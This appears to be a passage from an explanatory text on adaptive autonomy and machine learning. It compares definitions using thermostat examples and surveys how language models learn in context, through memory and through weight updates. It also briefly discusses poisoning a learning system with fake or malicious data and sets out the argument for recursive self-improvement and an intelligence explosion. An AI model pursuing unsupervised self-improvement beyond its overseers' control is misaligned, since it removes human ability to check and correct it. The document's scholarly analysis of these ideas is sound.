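On this view, adaptive autonomy comes in degrees, even though its definition sets a minimum. A thermostat that adjusts one number and a neural network that adjusts billions both meet that minimum, but their degrees of adaptive autonomy are very different. Wheeler also thinks Boden's account stops short of full autonomy, because it includes learning and self-modification but not an agent's ability to arrive at its own life-plan and revise it in light of evidence. A machine could therefore score well on Boden's axes even if people set its final goal.

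Ezenkwu and Starkey (2019), in *Machine Autonomy*, take a stricter position and make learning one of five attributes that every autonomous system must have, along with perception, actuation, context-awareness and decision-making. They object to the popular definition of an autonomous robot as one that works without ongoing human intervention, because a robot whose designer gave it all the knowledge it needs in advance would still qualify. On their view, a truly autonomous system with suitable sensors and actuators would learn to cope in an unfamiliar domain without anyone changing its algorithm. In support, they cite an experiment in which researchers rerouted signals from a ferret's eyes to its auditory pathway, and the auditory cortex learned to process them.

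None of the five thermostats would pass that test. Version 3, for example, could do nothing with a camera. Ezenkwu and Starkey's list of attributes is less strict than their test because it counts independence from any one domain as a higher attribute, which the lowest level of autonomy lacks. They also warn that "not all learning agents are autonomous". A program that learns to label photographs, for instance, may take no action in its surroundings. On their account, learning is necessary for autonomy but not sufficient. The definition of adaptive autonomy also requires learning for the adaptive level, but it allows machines below that level to be called autonomous.

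### Autonomy by results

Antsaklis always defines autonomy relative to the goals *G* that a system has to reach and the uncertainties *U* that it may meet, without specifying the means. A system is autonomous with respect to *G* and *U* if it can reach every goal without outside help, despite every uncertainty. He compares the word to "optimal", which is too vague to use until someone has named the criterion and the constraints. The uncertainties are essential because a designer who knew everything about a machine and its environment could program every step beforehand. A car in city traffic is much harder to make autonomous than a train on rails between airport terminals because the car meets many more surprises.

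Antsaklis then defines the level of autonomy *L* as a product:

*L* = *M*<sub>G</sub> × *M*<sub>U</sub>

Here *M*<sub>G</sub> measures the number, difficulty and importance of the goals the system can achieve, and *M*<sub>U</sub> measures the uncertainties under which it can achieve them.

The thermostats have a single goal, so *M*<sub>G</sub> can be 1 for all of them. Suppose the family tolerates an error of five minutes either way, and *M*<sub>U</sub> is the range of warm-up times a thermostat can handle. A fixed start at 6:30 works for houses that need 25 to 35 minutes, a range of 10. If version 3 can settle anywhere between 10 and 120 minutes, its range is 110, and its level of autonomy is eleven times as high. The factor of eleven means little, since another way of measuring uncertainty would give another number, but the ranking is more reliable. Antsaklis concedes that measurement is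 "non-trivial", above all when two systems have different goals. He uses the same reasoning to argue that an adaptive controller has more autonomy than a fixed one, because it can keep a system stable through larger changes in the system's parameters.

In most practical cases, both views rank the learner higher, though for different reasons. But a learner can also do worse than a fixed controller. Suppose an engineer sets version 3's correction rate to 2.5. The estimate goes from 30 minutes to 80, then to 5, then to 117.5, and the errors keep growing. This thermostat has adaptive autonomy because it changes its parameters from its own experience, but it has almost no autonomy on Antsaklis's measure.

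Version 5 shows how much Antsaklis's concept of autonomy differs from the philosophers'. A philosopher in Kant's tradition might consider it the first version that is really autonomous, since it sets its own goal. Antsaklis would have to rate its autonomy at zero with respect to the goal of a warm room, however well it looked after the boiler.

Sifakis also ties autonomy to what a system can do and not to specific techniques, but he is not wholly on the side of results. He defines autonomy as the capacity to achieve coordinated goals by one's own means, without human intervention, while adapting to changes in the environment. He divides it into five functions:

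- perception, which interprets ambiguous input;
- reflection, which builds and updates a model of the environment;
- goal management, which chooses among possible goals;
- planning, which works out how to reach the chosen goals;
- self-adaptation, which adjusts behaviour through learning and reasoning.

An autonomous agent uses at least one of these. Sifakis calls an ordinary thermostat automated because it uses none of them. Its controller and goals are fixed, and its readings need no interpretation. He considers machine learning essential for dealing with ambiguous input and unpredictable surroundings, but he thinks it can meet only a small portion of the needs of autonomous systems, and he notes other ways to build components that perceive and control. On his account, a machine that plans but never learns can be autonomous, which Ezenkwu and Starkey deny. Yet his definition of self-adaptation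 includes learning, and one of his examples is using learning techniques to estimate parameters. Version 3's warm-up estimate alone would probably qualify it as autonomous.

| Version | What changes in operation | Term | Role of experience (Boden) | Level for a warm room (Antsaklis) | Verdict (Sifakis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed threshold | Heater on or off | Automation or operational autonomy | Almost none | Low | Automated |
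| 2. Feedback, preset gain | Heater output | Operational autonomy | Almost none | Low | Automated |
| 3. Learned warm-up time | The estimate | Adaptive autonomy | Sets one number | Higher, as it suits more houses | Probably autonomous |
| 4. Adjustable correction rate | The estimate and the rate | Adaptive autonomy | Also sets how fast it learns | Higher than version 3 only if it copes with more | Probably autonomous |
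| 5. Another goal | The final goal | Full autonomy | Depends on how the new goal arose | Zero | Autonomous, if it manages its own goals |

### When a fixed controller does just as well

The two views differ on how to rate a fixed controller and a learning one that perform equally well. Suppose a rival thermostat never learns, but has a sensor that measures how fast the house loses heat and a table that gives a warm-up time for every reading. On the first morning it looks up 50 minutes and warms the house on time. When the family replaces the windows, the reading changes and it looks up 30 minutes. After the first week, the family couldn't tell it from version 3. Antsaklis would rate the two equally, or perhaps the rival slightly higher because it had no cold mornings at the start. On the experience view, only version 3 has gained any control that its designer did not build in.

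The tie lasts only while events stay within the range the designer foresaw. If a radiator valve sticks and warming up takes 90 minutes, the house loses heat at the same rate as before, so the rival still allows 50 minutes. Version 3 moves to 70, then 80, then 85. A defender of Antsaklis can fairly reply that the two were never equal, since version 3 could handle an uncertainty that the rival couldn't. The designer could also add a sensor for the valve. But to match version 3 after every possible sequence of mornings, the rival would have to store what had happened and have an entry for every sequence. That table would be version 3's learning rule written out in full, and a machine that used it would have adaptive autonomy too.

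Antsaklis's measure is the better guide for the family. They want a warm room, so a table that works from the first day is more useful to them than a learning rule that needs a week of practice. The measure also lets an engineer compare very different designs without arguing about what counts as learning.

Results alone are less help to someone who has to vouch for the machine's future behaviour. The rival's table already contains everything the rival will ever do when it is sold. Version 3's behaviour next winter depends on what happens in the house before then, and a fortnight with a broken window could leave it starting far too early once the window is mended. Results alone also can't show whether a machine is improving itself, because performance rises in the same way whether the machine finds a better number or its manufacturer sends one. Antsaklis could record the manufacturer's update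 as outside intervention, but his measure doesn't distinguish a machine that changes itself from one that stays the same if neither needs intervention. That is a good reason to define adaptive autonomy by its mechanism and measure performance separately.

### Hard cases

A learned but frozen policy is the most important test of the definition. Suppose the manufacturer runs version 3 for a month in a test house, copies the learned value of 50 minutes into ten thousand new units and switches the learning off. Experience shaped that number, so the copies deserve some credit on a loose reading of Boden's first aspect. Wheeler would probably disagree. He counts learning towards autonomy because it makes identical machines diverge, as with the two vacuum cleaners in different homes. The ten thousand copies respond identically in every house, and their number comes from another unit's experience,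 so their autonomy is operational rather than adaptive.

The unit from the test house is harder to classify, because its number comes from its own experience. But if the manufacturer sells it with learning turned off, nothing that happens in its new home can change the number. It then has operational autonomy, although it had adaptive autonomy during the test.

Whether the policy can still change may also affect who is responsible for it. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a reply to Floridi and Sanders, considers an artificial agent controlled by tables that may be unmodifiable, modifiable or fully modifiable, and distinguishes the user's view of the agent from the designer's. It argues that an agent whose table is unmodifiable from the designer's view is not a moral agent, and that the designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. On that reasoning, the manufacturer is responsible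 for the frozen copies, however much learning went into the table.

Whether a system has adaptive autonomy can depend on what counts as part of the system. Boden describes evolutionary robotics experiments in which the neural networks of simulated insect-like robots changed over many generations. If a task didn't require whiskers, the network could lose its links to them and the eyes could take over the unused units. An individual robot that kept the same network all its life would have only operational autonomy, since the changes came between generations. But the researchers could also build a physical robot to the evolved design, let it roam, and feed its successes and failures back into the simulation, where they influenced later generations. The robot and the simulation together then have adaptive autonomy, even if the robot alone does not. The same is true of a thermostat and its manufacturer's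 computer if the thermostat reports to the computer every morning and receives a new estimate every night.

Complex behaviour can also arise without learning. Boden's example is Boids, a 1987 computer model of flocking by Craig Reynolds. Each simulated bird keeps a minimum distance from other objects, matches the average velocity of its neighbours and moves towards their centre. Together, these rules produce a flock that divides around an obstacle and re-forms on the far side, although no rule describes the flock as a whole. Boden would give this some credit under self-generation, because the behaviour emerges and the programmer need not have foreseen it. But the three rules don't change with experience, so the Boids have no adaptive autonomy.

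Two other writers doubt that such emergence is enough. Wheeler notes that self-organisation occurs in chemical reactions and slime moulds, so it can't be enough to make an agent autonomous. Sifakis denies that self-organisation is an intrinsic property of autonomous systems. On his account, an ordinary network of simple controllers is self-organising if it can switch between several ways of coordinating.

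A harder case is a graphics program by Karl Sims, which Boden also discusses. It starts with a rule that generates an image and makes nineteen random variations of that rule, so the screen shows twenty images. A person picks one image to mutate further or two to combine, and can repeat this for as many generations as they like. The rules change during use in response to what happens. The results can be so intricate that Sims can't always explain them, even with the code in front of him.

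Sims's program supplies variations, but it has no measure of a good image, and a person does all the selecting. Because it has no goal, it lacks the autonomy that learning is meant to extend. A system that recommends videos also depends on human choices, but it has a coded target, such as clicks, and calculates for itself which changes to its weights will bring it closer to that target. Boden mentions that Sims could have given his program automatic selection rules. It would then have had a target too, and could arguably have been called adaptively autonomous.

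### Other meanings of the phrase

In much of robotics, "adaptive autonomy" means that a machine's degree of autonomy changes with conditions, as control shifts between the machine and a person. Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2008), in *Adaptive Autonomy for a Human-Robot Architecture*, describe a trade-off for operators of uninhabited vehicles. Manual control usually inspires confidence but gives the operator a heavy workload, and full autonomy lies at the other extreme. Antsaklis also uses the phrase in this sense, giving the examples of a driver who takes over pumping the brakes from the car, and a car that takes over when it detects that the driver has become less alert.

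*Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems* (Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues, 2021) proposes a detailed version of adaptive autonomy for machines that make their own decisions while people supervise. Its examples come from DroneResponse, a system of small drones for emergency missions. Each drone would estimate how far it could trust its vision model from the model's uncertainty and from signs that the current surroundings differ from the training data. When reliability dropped, the drone would temporarily lower its level of autonomy and involve a person more closely in decisions. The proposal is limited to tasks in which people have time to react. The workshop paper describes an approach and its open problems, so it can't show how well the method works in flight.

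Such a drone would need only a fixed rule, such as "ask the operator whenever estimated reliability falls below 70 per cent". It would pass decisions to the operator when it entered fog and take them back when it left, with the same policy as before. Version 3 of the thermostat learns every morning but never passes control to anyone. The two meanings of "adaptive autonomy" are therefore independent. A machine could combine them by learning from the operator's corrections how to adjust the 70 per cent threshold.

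Aeronyde's autonomy scale for drones, described in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2023), runs from level 0 to level 6 and calls level 5 "adaptive autonomy". At this level, the allocation of functions has to adapt to changes in the environment. It ranks above "high automation", where the drone can fly itself full-time under the right conditions. This ranking is odd if reallocating functions can mean giving some of them back to the pilot.

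The term has a stricter meaning in cognitive science. In *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour*, Barandiaran develops a notion of "behavioural adaptive autonomy" for studying living and artificial agents. Barandiaran argues that before a system can produce its own laws, it must construct and sustain itself over time. Basic autonomy in this sense means regulating the flow of matter and energy the system needs to maintain itself. A bacterium does this, but none of the five thermostats does, not even the one that picks its own goal, because people build, power and repair them.

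*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026), an independently published paper by a single author, proposes the related term "artificial adaptive intelligence" for a stage between narrow and general AI. A system reaches this stage to the extent that it needs no hyperparameters set by people while performing competitively on a wide range of tasks. Hyperparameters are the settings that people choose around the learning itself, such as version 3's correction rate. Kriuk concedes that no system without hyperparameters exists yet. Letting a machine tune its own settings does not necessarily reduce the number that people must choose. Version 4 sets its own correction rate, but someone had to decide where the rate starts, how fast it rises and falls, and where it stops.

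## Which present AI systems learn from their own operation?

Most language models learn nothing lasting from their users, because the developer trains the weights and then freezes them before release. Such a model has operational autonomy at most. But the products people use contain more than weights, and experience can change them in four places: the text of the current conversation, the notes and skills a product keeps between conversations, the weights themselves if a program updates them during use, and the next version of the model if the developer trains it on records from the last one.

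Suppose a travel agency in London drafts itineraries with an assistant built on a language model. An employee tells the assistant that 03/04 in the agency's bookings means 3 April, not 4 March. How long the assistant keeps getting its dates right depends on where the correction is stored.

### The current conversation

A language model writes text one small piece at a time. For each piece, it processes everything in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. The employee's correction is now part of that text, so it influences every later answer in the conversation, although the model's weights don't change. Researchers call this in-context learning and often test it by putting a few solved examples in the prompt, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", and checking whether the model labels a new review correctly.

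The effect ends with the conversation, so on Tuesday the assistant may well read 03/04 as 4 March again. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as "long-term memory loss". Nothing passes from one call to the next unless a person or program copies it into the new prompt.

In-context learning happens automatically as the model processes its input, but people decide much of what that input contains. Kriuk treats choosing a prompt and choosing what a system retrieves as forms of setting hyperparameters, so a model that adapts in this way still depends on human tuning.

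Researchers disagree about whether in-context learning is really learning. Sceptics think the examples in a prompt only help the model find abilities it acquired in training, a view that *Learning without training* (2025) traces to a 2021 paper by Reynolds and McDonell. *Memorization in In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues, 2024) found some support for this view. Adding examples to the prompt usually revealed more memorised training data, most effectively when the examples had no labels. Where examples improved performance, the improvement was strongly correlated with memorisation. Some of the apparent learning may therefore be recall, though the correlation doesn't prove that memorisation caused the improvement.

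Recall can't be the whole explanation, because no training text contains the agency's date format. *Learning without training* also cites experiments in which transformers, the type of network behind most language models, picked up various mathematical functions from examples in the prompt about as accurately as least squares, a standard statistical method for fitting a formula to data. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2024) takes the middle position its title describes. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) also takes a middle position. It concludes that the process fits the mathematical definition of learning, even though the model does not explicitly encode what it observes and relies on its prior knowledge and the examples.

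Part of the dispute over whether in-context learning counts as learning is about words. *Nested Learning* (2025) defines in-context learning as a model's ability to adapt to and learn from a given context, which makes it learning by definition. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) more usefully suggests treating learning in context and learning in weights as the same general process at different scopes.

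Under the convention adopted for the thermostats, a lesson has to outlast the episode in which it was learned. If each conversation is an episode, the date correction is lost when the episode ends, and the assistant has only operational autonomy. But suppose an agent books forty trips in one session and avoids a mistake on the fortieth that it made on the first. If each trip is an episode, the lesson has outlasted its episode, and the agent has adaptive autonomy until the session ends. In-context learning is therefore real but short-lived, and it supports adaptive autonomy only where one context covers many tasks.

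### Notes and skills

A language model's scaffold is the program around it that provides tools, memory and a working loop. A scaffold can let an assistant save the note "In this agency's bookings the day comes before the month" to a file on Monday, then add that note to the model's context on Tuesday. The model's weights don't change, but the assistant now reads the same booking differently because of its earlier experience. A skill works in much the same way, except that the file holds a procedure, such as the steps for rebooking a missed connection. Notes and skills continue to affect the assistant until someone deletes them or the scaffold fails to find them. The developer decides whether the product has a memory, and the model usually selects what to store in it.

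An agent that edits its own memory has a limited form of adaptive autonomy. Its policy is the behaviour of the whole system, and experience has lastingly changed that behaviour. However, the model's frozen weights determine what the agent can do with a note, so a note can supply a fact or a method but can't make the model better at following the method. The rules for writing and retrieving notes also usually stay as the developer wrote them. *Reglos* (2026) describes an exception, in which a coding agent proposes new code for the memory system and a model from a different family reviews each change, while the model that does the user's tasks stays frozen.

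Some writers would not call this learning, or not much of it. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) grades AI agents on five separate dimensions, among them "learning and adaptation" and "temporal coherence", which includes memory. A personal assistant that remembers its user's preferences gets the middle grade for temporal coherence but the lowest for learning. The distinction is hard to apply consistently. Bent gives the middle grade for learning to the characters of Smallville, a simulated town run by language models, even though they too learn mainly by storing and retrieving memories.

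*AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how much memory helps. It tested five ways of storing experience with three frozen models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents worked through 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks, including software repair, web research and telecom customer service. After each task, an agent recorded what it had learned. It never saw the right answers, so it had to judge its work from clues such as whether its code ran. The baseline was the same model with no memory.

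The average gain was small, at 1.37 percentage points when each benchmark had its own memory. When the agent kept one memory for all the tasks, the gain was 0.90 points with the tasks shuffled together and 0.75 with the benchmarks taken in order. With 300 tasks, one point is three tasks. Yan and colleagues averaged the memory results over three task orders but did not report the spread for the baseline, so it is hard to tell gains of this size from chance.

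The averages hide large differences between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat its baseline in 14 of 15 combinations of memory method and task arrangement, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 13, but GPT-5.4 in only 4. Yan and colleagues suggest that an agent which fails most of its tasks fills its memory with bad lessons. This is plausible, but it rests on three models, and GPT-5.4's baseline score on HLE, a test of expert academic knowledge, looks odd at 2 per cent, compared with Gemini's 52 per cent. A gap that wide may reflect the test set-up more than the model, and Yan and colleagues accept that their ranking of the models may not hold elsewhere. GPT-5.4 also did better with a suitable memory method. A-Mem, which links notes to one another and retrieves only those related to the current task, raised its average from 45.8 to 48.8 per cent.

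Lessons from one kind of task can make an agent worse at another. ACE, a method that keeps a growing list of strategies in the prompt, raised Claude Opus 4.7's score on the telecom tasks from 80 to 93.3 per cent when the list came only from such tasks. When the list included lessons from all six benchmarks, the score fell to 72 per cent. Averaged over the three models and all the benchmarks, ACE with a mixed memory scored 1.26 points below the baseline, while A-Mem scored 2.22 points above it. For an agent that does varied work, finding the relevant lesson seems to matter as much as recording it.

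Other work from 2026 gives a similarly mixed picture:

- *Memory as Belief* (2026) reports a method whose advantage over having no memory generally grew as the agent completed more tasks. Some rival methods fell below the no-memory baseline at certain stages. The paper warns that some stages were harder than others, which could affect the trend.
- *Mem²Evolve* (2026) found that starting an agent with memories from the same benchmark helped on every benchmark tested. Most of the gain came from a fairly small memory, and enlarging it brought diminishing returns.
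- *Reglos* cites a result from PersonaMem-v2, a test of how well a system works out a user's changing preferences. Most memory systems did worse there than a plain search through the raw record of past conversations.

The PersonaMem-v2 result weakens the case for calling these systems learners. If searching the full record works better than consulting the agent's notes, the agent lost useful information when it condensed its experience into notes. The full record still changes later behaviour, but the agent can store it without judging what is worth keeping.

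Another problem, according to *Live-Evo* (2026), is that many tests of learning during use only split a fixed benchmark into parts. The world changes while a real agent works, so a lesson from January may be wrong in March. The paper therefore tests its memory system on ten weeks of forecasting questions about real events.

### Why updating the weights is hard

Writing the date correction into the model's weights would remove the need to find a note. Updating the weights would also let a system learn things that are hard to put into words, such as a feel for which itineraries clients will accept. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of change, which improves the model itself, from the way agents adapt through tools and memory. Developers rarely risk it in a model that people are already using, partly because new training can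 make the model forget what it learned before.

In catastrophic forgetting, a network that learns something new loses what it knew before. The robot vacuum cleaner can illustrate this if it gets a second weight. It now predicts the dust on a patch as

*w*₁ × (dust sensor reading) + *w*₂ × (1 on carpet, 0 on hard floor)

On a dirty carpet, the sensor reads 1 and the machine collects 1 gram of dust. The machine has learned to predict this correctly, with a weight of 0.5 on the sensor reading (*w*₁) and 0.5 on the carpet input. It then spends a week in a tiled kitchen, where sunlight makes the sensor read 1 although there is no dust. The machine predicts 0.5 grams there but collects 0. Because the carpet input is 0 on tile, the learning rule can only correct *w*₁, and after enough attempts it drives *w*₁ close to 0. Back on the dirty carpet, the machine now predicts about 0.5 grams instead of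 1.

The machine could have learned both lessons, since weights of 0 and 1 fit both the carpet and the kitchen. It forgot the first because the two cases shared a weight and it trained only on the new one. Alternating between carpet and kitchen, which engineers call rehearsal or replay, would have moved the weights steadily towards 0 and 1 under the same learning rule. A language model has billions of shared weights, and nobody can retrain it on everything it has learned after each correction.

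*CLaaS* (2026) describes a system that updates a model's weights from feedback on predictions made in deployment. The system also uses replay, which mixes in stored experience from earlier work. The paper cites a finding that forgetting gets worse as language models grow. If that holds generally, experiments on small models may understate the problem.

Bad data is a second difficulty. Developers can inspect training data beforehand, but a system that learns in use takes whatever it receives, and some people have reasons to mislead it. A film studio could buy thousands of fake clicks to make a video recommender favour its trailers. If the travel assistant used one set of weights for all its customers, a prankster at one agency could corrupt the dates at every other. Honest data could also cause errors, because the London correction is wrong for an agency in New York. A note can stay in one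 customer's file, where someone can read and delete it, but a single bad lesson is harder to remove from the weights. Restoring an older copy of the weights also discards the good lessons learned since, so a slow, harmful drift is hard to reverse.

Then there is the cost, and computing may be the smaller part of it. A common economy is the low-rank adapter. Instead of changing a large table of weights *W*, the program leaves it alone and adds the product of two thin tables, *B* and *A*:

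*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, training adjusts 128,000 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many.

No such shortcut exists for checking the result. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning in deployment is the loss of certification. A released model has benchmark results, reviews by people who tried to make it misbehave, and sometimes approval from an outside body. All of these apply to one exact set of weights, so a single update puts them all in doubt. Autonomy certificates would have the same problem with the hourly recommender. The paper proposes a method meant to let a model keep learning without changing the file its developer released.

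### SEAL: a model that writes its own lessons

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, the best-known experimental system of this type. The model reads a passage and writes a list of the passage's implications, called a self-edit, much as people preparing for an exam often rewrite a textbook as notes before memorising it. A program then trains a low-rank adapter on the self-edit, and the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

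The model first learns to write useful self-edits through reinforcement learning. For each of 50 passages, it writes five self-edits. The program uses each one to make a separate updated model, tests that model, and picks the self-edit that led to the best score. The reward therefore depends on how well the model learned from its own text, regardless of how the text reads to a person. The original model then trains on the selected self-edits, which makes it more likely to write similar ones. Two such rounds produced the final version.

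Zweiger and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, and passages from SQuAD, a standard reading test. They trained the model on one passage at a time and on 200 passages together. The table gives the percentage of questions it answered correctly without the passage in its prompt.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
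| Passage and implications by the same model, before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and implications by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone hardly helped, so the form of the training material matters a great deal. SEAL's self-edits did slightly better than those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model, on single passages, and clearly better on 200. Reinforcement learning added 7.3 points on single passages but only 2.8 in the harder test with 200, where asking the original model for implications had already achieved most of the gain. Further rounds brought diminishing returns.

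A second experiment used puzzles from ARC, in which a solver has to infer a rule from a few example grids. Here a self-edit was a choice of training settings, such as whether to add rotated copies of the examples and how large each weight update should be. After reinforcement learning, the small model Llama-3.2-1B solved the puzzle following 72.5 per cent of its self-edits, up from 20 per cent before. It solved none of the puzzles when it only saw the examples in its prompt. The test had only eight puzzles with five self-edits each, so those percentages are 29 and 8 successes out of 40. Zweiger and colleagues had also selected puzzles that the model could solve with the best settings chosen by people, and those settings succeeded every time. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of skill at puzzles, but it suggests that a model can learn to adjust its own learning, as version 4 of the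 thermostat did with its correction rate.

Both experiments mostly tested updates in isolation. When Zweiger and colleagues updated the model after each passage in a stream, its accuracy on earlier passages declined gradually but didn't collapse, even though they had taken no special measures against forgetting. The method is also slow. Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, so a round of 250 would take two to three hours if the program tested them one after another.

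SEAL generates its own training material, but people chose nearly everything else. They picked the passages and supplied the questions and answers that determined the reward. A travel agency's bookings don't come with questions and answers like these. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own test questions while the passage is still in its context. That would make the system more independent, but its reward would then depend on tests it wrote itself.

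### Twenty facts in a row

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, studied successive updates, which SEAL handled badly. They invented facts, such as a metal called Zorvathine that melts when cooled below −10°C, and trained Qwen3 models with 4 or 8 billion weights on twenty such facts, one after another. Their questions tested whether a model could both repeat a fact and use it. For example, a model should work out that a Zorvathine container can't hold liquid nitrogen, because the cold would melt it.

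The result depended heavily on the teaching material. When each fact was taught as the same statement in two fixed formats, the 4-billion-weight model answered 1 per cent of questions about the first nineteen facts correctly after learning the twentieth. When each fact was taught through 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and consequences, it answered 46 per cent correctly. Repeating the test with different facts gave 2.9 and 36.8 per cent.

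Another technique, distillation, did worse than direct training on the varied examples. In distillation, one copy of the model, the teacher, has the fact in its prompt, and training pushes the learner, whose prompt lacks the fact, towards the teacher's output. Accuracy on earlier facts was 13 per cent when the teacher wrote the practice answers. When the learner wrote them, it was 27 or 31 per cent, depending on how the program measured the difference between the two models' outputs.

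O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten more, varying the material for each stage separately. Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on the first by 37.6 points on average, while using them for the first fact made no clear difference. An operator therefore can't ensure that a model retains a correction by teaching it well once, because retention depends on every later update.

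Forgetting was also less complete than the test scores suggest. When the model had learned a fact by repetition and could no longer use it at all, the statement of that fact typically kept 69 per cent of the increase in probability it had gained from training. About two thirds of the wrong answers about such facts contained material from a fact the model had learned later. The old fact had apparently left a trace that newer ones masked, although O'Neill and colleagues did not show that anyone could recover it. They also tried to keep successive adapters from overlapping, but the overlap was already very small, and reducing it brought no clear improvement.

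The facts in these experiments deliberately contradicted what the model had already learned, which may have made them unusually hard to learn. Repeated statements also changed the weights more than varied examples did, so some of the benefit of variety may come from smaller updates. Even so, the updated model retained less than half of twenty facts, while the unmodified model answered 91 per cent of questions correctly when the relevant fact was in the prompt, though under more generous marking. For a simple correction like the agency's date format, a stored note is currently by far the better choice.

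### Retraining by the developer

The slowest way for experience to change a model is through its developer. The developer records how people use the product, selects some of the records, trains a new version on them, tests it and releases it. These changes can last for many generations of the model, and the developer decides whether to make them. The employee's correction might be one of millions of records. The developer might not select it, and perhaps shouldn't, given the agencies in New York. Changing the model for everyone is a poor way to meet one customer's needs, which is another reason to keep such lessons in notes.

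Bent places periodic retraining at the lowest grade of learning. Bent's example is a program that sorts documents and updates its thresholds in occasional training sessions on checked data, but can't adapt while it works. Systems that learn during operation rank higher, and those that learn continuously and transfer what they learn between areas rank highest. The ranking is based on how often a system learns and how widely it applies what it learns, not on who runs the learning process.

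That omission matters for adaptive autonomy. The hourly video recommender also learns in batches, but a program runs the whole process up to the engineer's approval. When a company retrains a language model, its staff choose the records and the training method and decide when to begin, so each released version has only operational autonomy, like the thermostats with a frozen estimate. If we count the staff as part of a larger system that learns, much of that system's adaptability comes from people.

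Yang and colleagues use a similar criterion for self-improvement. The loop may include outside components, such as teacher models and automatic verifiers that judge whether an answer is good, but it must run without continuous human supervision. A company that automated the selection, training and testing of new versions could meet that condition even if it released a new model only twice a year.

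## Why would a system that learns be able to improve itself?

The learning rule that changes a system's policy is itself a piece of program, and programs can change. That is the starting point of the argument that a learner could improve itself and then go on to improve itself faster:

1. A learning system changes its policy in response to experience.
2. Its learning rule is also a procedure, so the system could in principle change that as well.
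3. A capable enough system could find a better learning rule than the one it has.
4. A better learning rule makes the search for the next improvement faster or more successful.
5. Therefore, a capable enough learning system could improve itself, and each improvement would help it find the next.

The conclusion is that recursive self-improvement is possible. A stronger claim is that repeated self-improvement would quickly take machines far beyond human ability, in an "intelligence explosion". This also requires that the gains not shrink too fast from one step to the next, and most of the dispute is about whether they would.

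### Getting better at a task and getting better at learning

Most learning does not satisfy premise 2. Version 3 of the thermostat corrects half the error in its warm-up estimate every morning. Suppose it has settled at 50 minutes and the family moves it to a house that needs 70. It is 20 minutes late on the first morning, then 10, then 5, exactly as it was in the old house. It had learned how long the old house takes to warm up, but that practice did not make it learn any faster in the new one.

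Version 4 also adjusts its correction rate, which rose from one half to 1 in the old house. In the new house, it is 20 minutes late once and on time the next day, so it has become better at learning. But version 3 may do better in a house where the warm-up time keeps varying.

Version 4 can't go much further, because its designer fixed the rule that adjusts the rate. A designer could make that rule adjustable too, but only by adding another fixed rule above it. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) calls all traditional learning algorithms "hardwired" for this reason. They may improve a policy, but they aren't part of it, so people have to invent better algorithms. SEAL is a partial exception because it learned to write better training material for itself, but the reinforcement learning procedure that taught it never changed.

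Getting better at a task helps a system improve itself only if the task overlaps with the work of improving the system. A vacuum cleaner that learns to collect more dust does not get better at writing software for vacuum cleaners. A language model that gets better at programming is a more serious candidate for self-improvement, because learning rules are programs.

### From the child machine to seed AI

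In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing proposed writing a simpler program like a child's mind and educating it, instead of imitating an adult mind. Experimenters would try one child machine after another and keep the better ones. He compared this to evolution, but hoped it would be faster because the experimenters could use their intelligence. He also asked how a machine's rules can change if they determine everything it will ever do, which is a puzzle for premise 2. He answered that the rules that change in learning are less ambitious ones, valid only for a time, and suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. In this scheme, each machine learns under rules that stay the same, and people redesign the child machine between attempts.

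In a 1965 article quoted in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine could take over the work of designing machines. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Since people designed the first one, it could design a machine better than itself. Good concluded that there would be an intelligence explosion and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

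Premise 3 is true by Good's definition, because a machine that couldn't outdo human designers wouldn't count as ultraintelligent. The definition doesn't establish whether anyone can build such a machine or how much better each successor would be.

In 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described a different process, in which AI systems become faster but not more intelligent. Chalmers calls it a speed explosion. Suppose that computer speed doubles every two years and that human-level AI systems take over the design work. After two years they run twice as fast, so they complete the next doubling in one year and the one after that in six months. The total time approaches four years, when speed would become infinite if physics allowed it.

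Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute writes in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that he coined the term "seed AI" in 1998. It roughly means an AI whose general problem-solving ability is slightly above the human level and which sets off the loop of self-improvement by designing better AIs. Chalmers thinks the first system could in principle be far below the human level if it could already improve itself, but he finds it unclear whether such systems exist.

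Early forecasts based on these ideas were wrong. According to Chalmers, Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Yudkowsky, in a 1996 essay he later marked obsolete, predicted a singularity by 2021. These failures are stronger evidence against the methods used to choose the dates, such as extrapolating hardware trends, than against the premises.

### A machine that proves its changes

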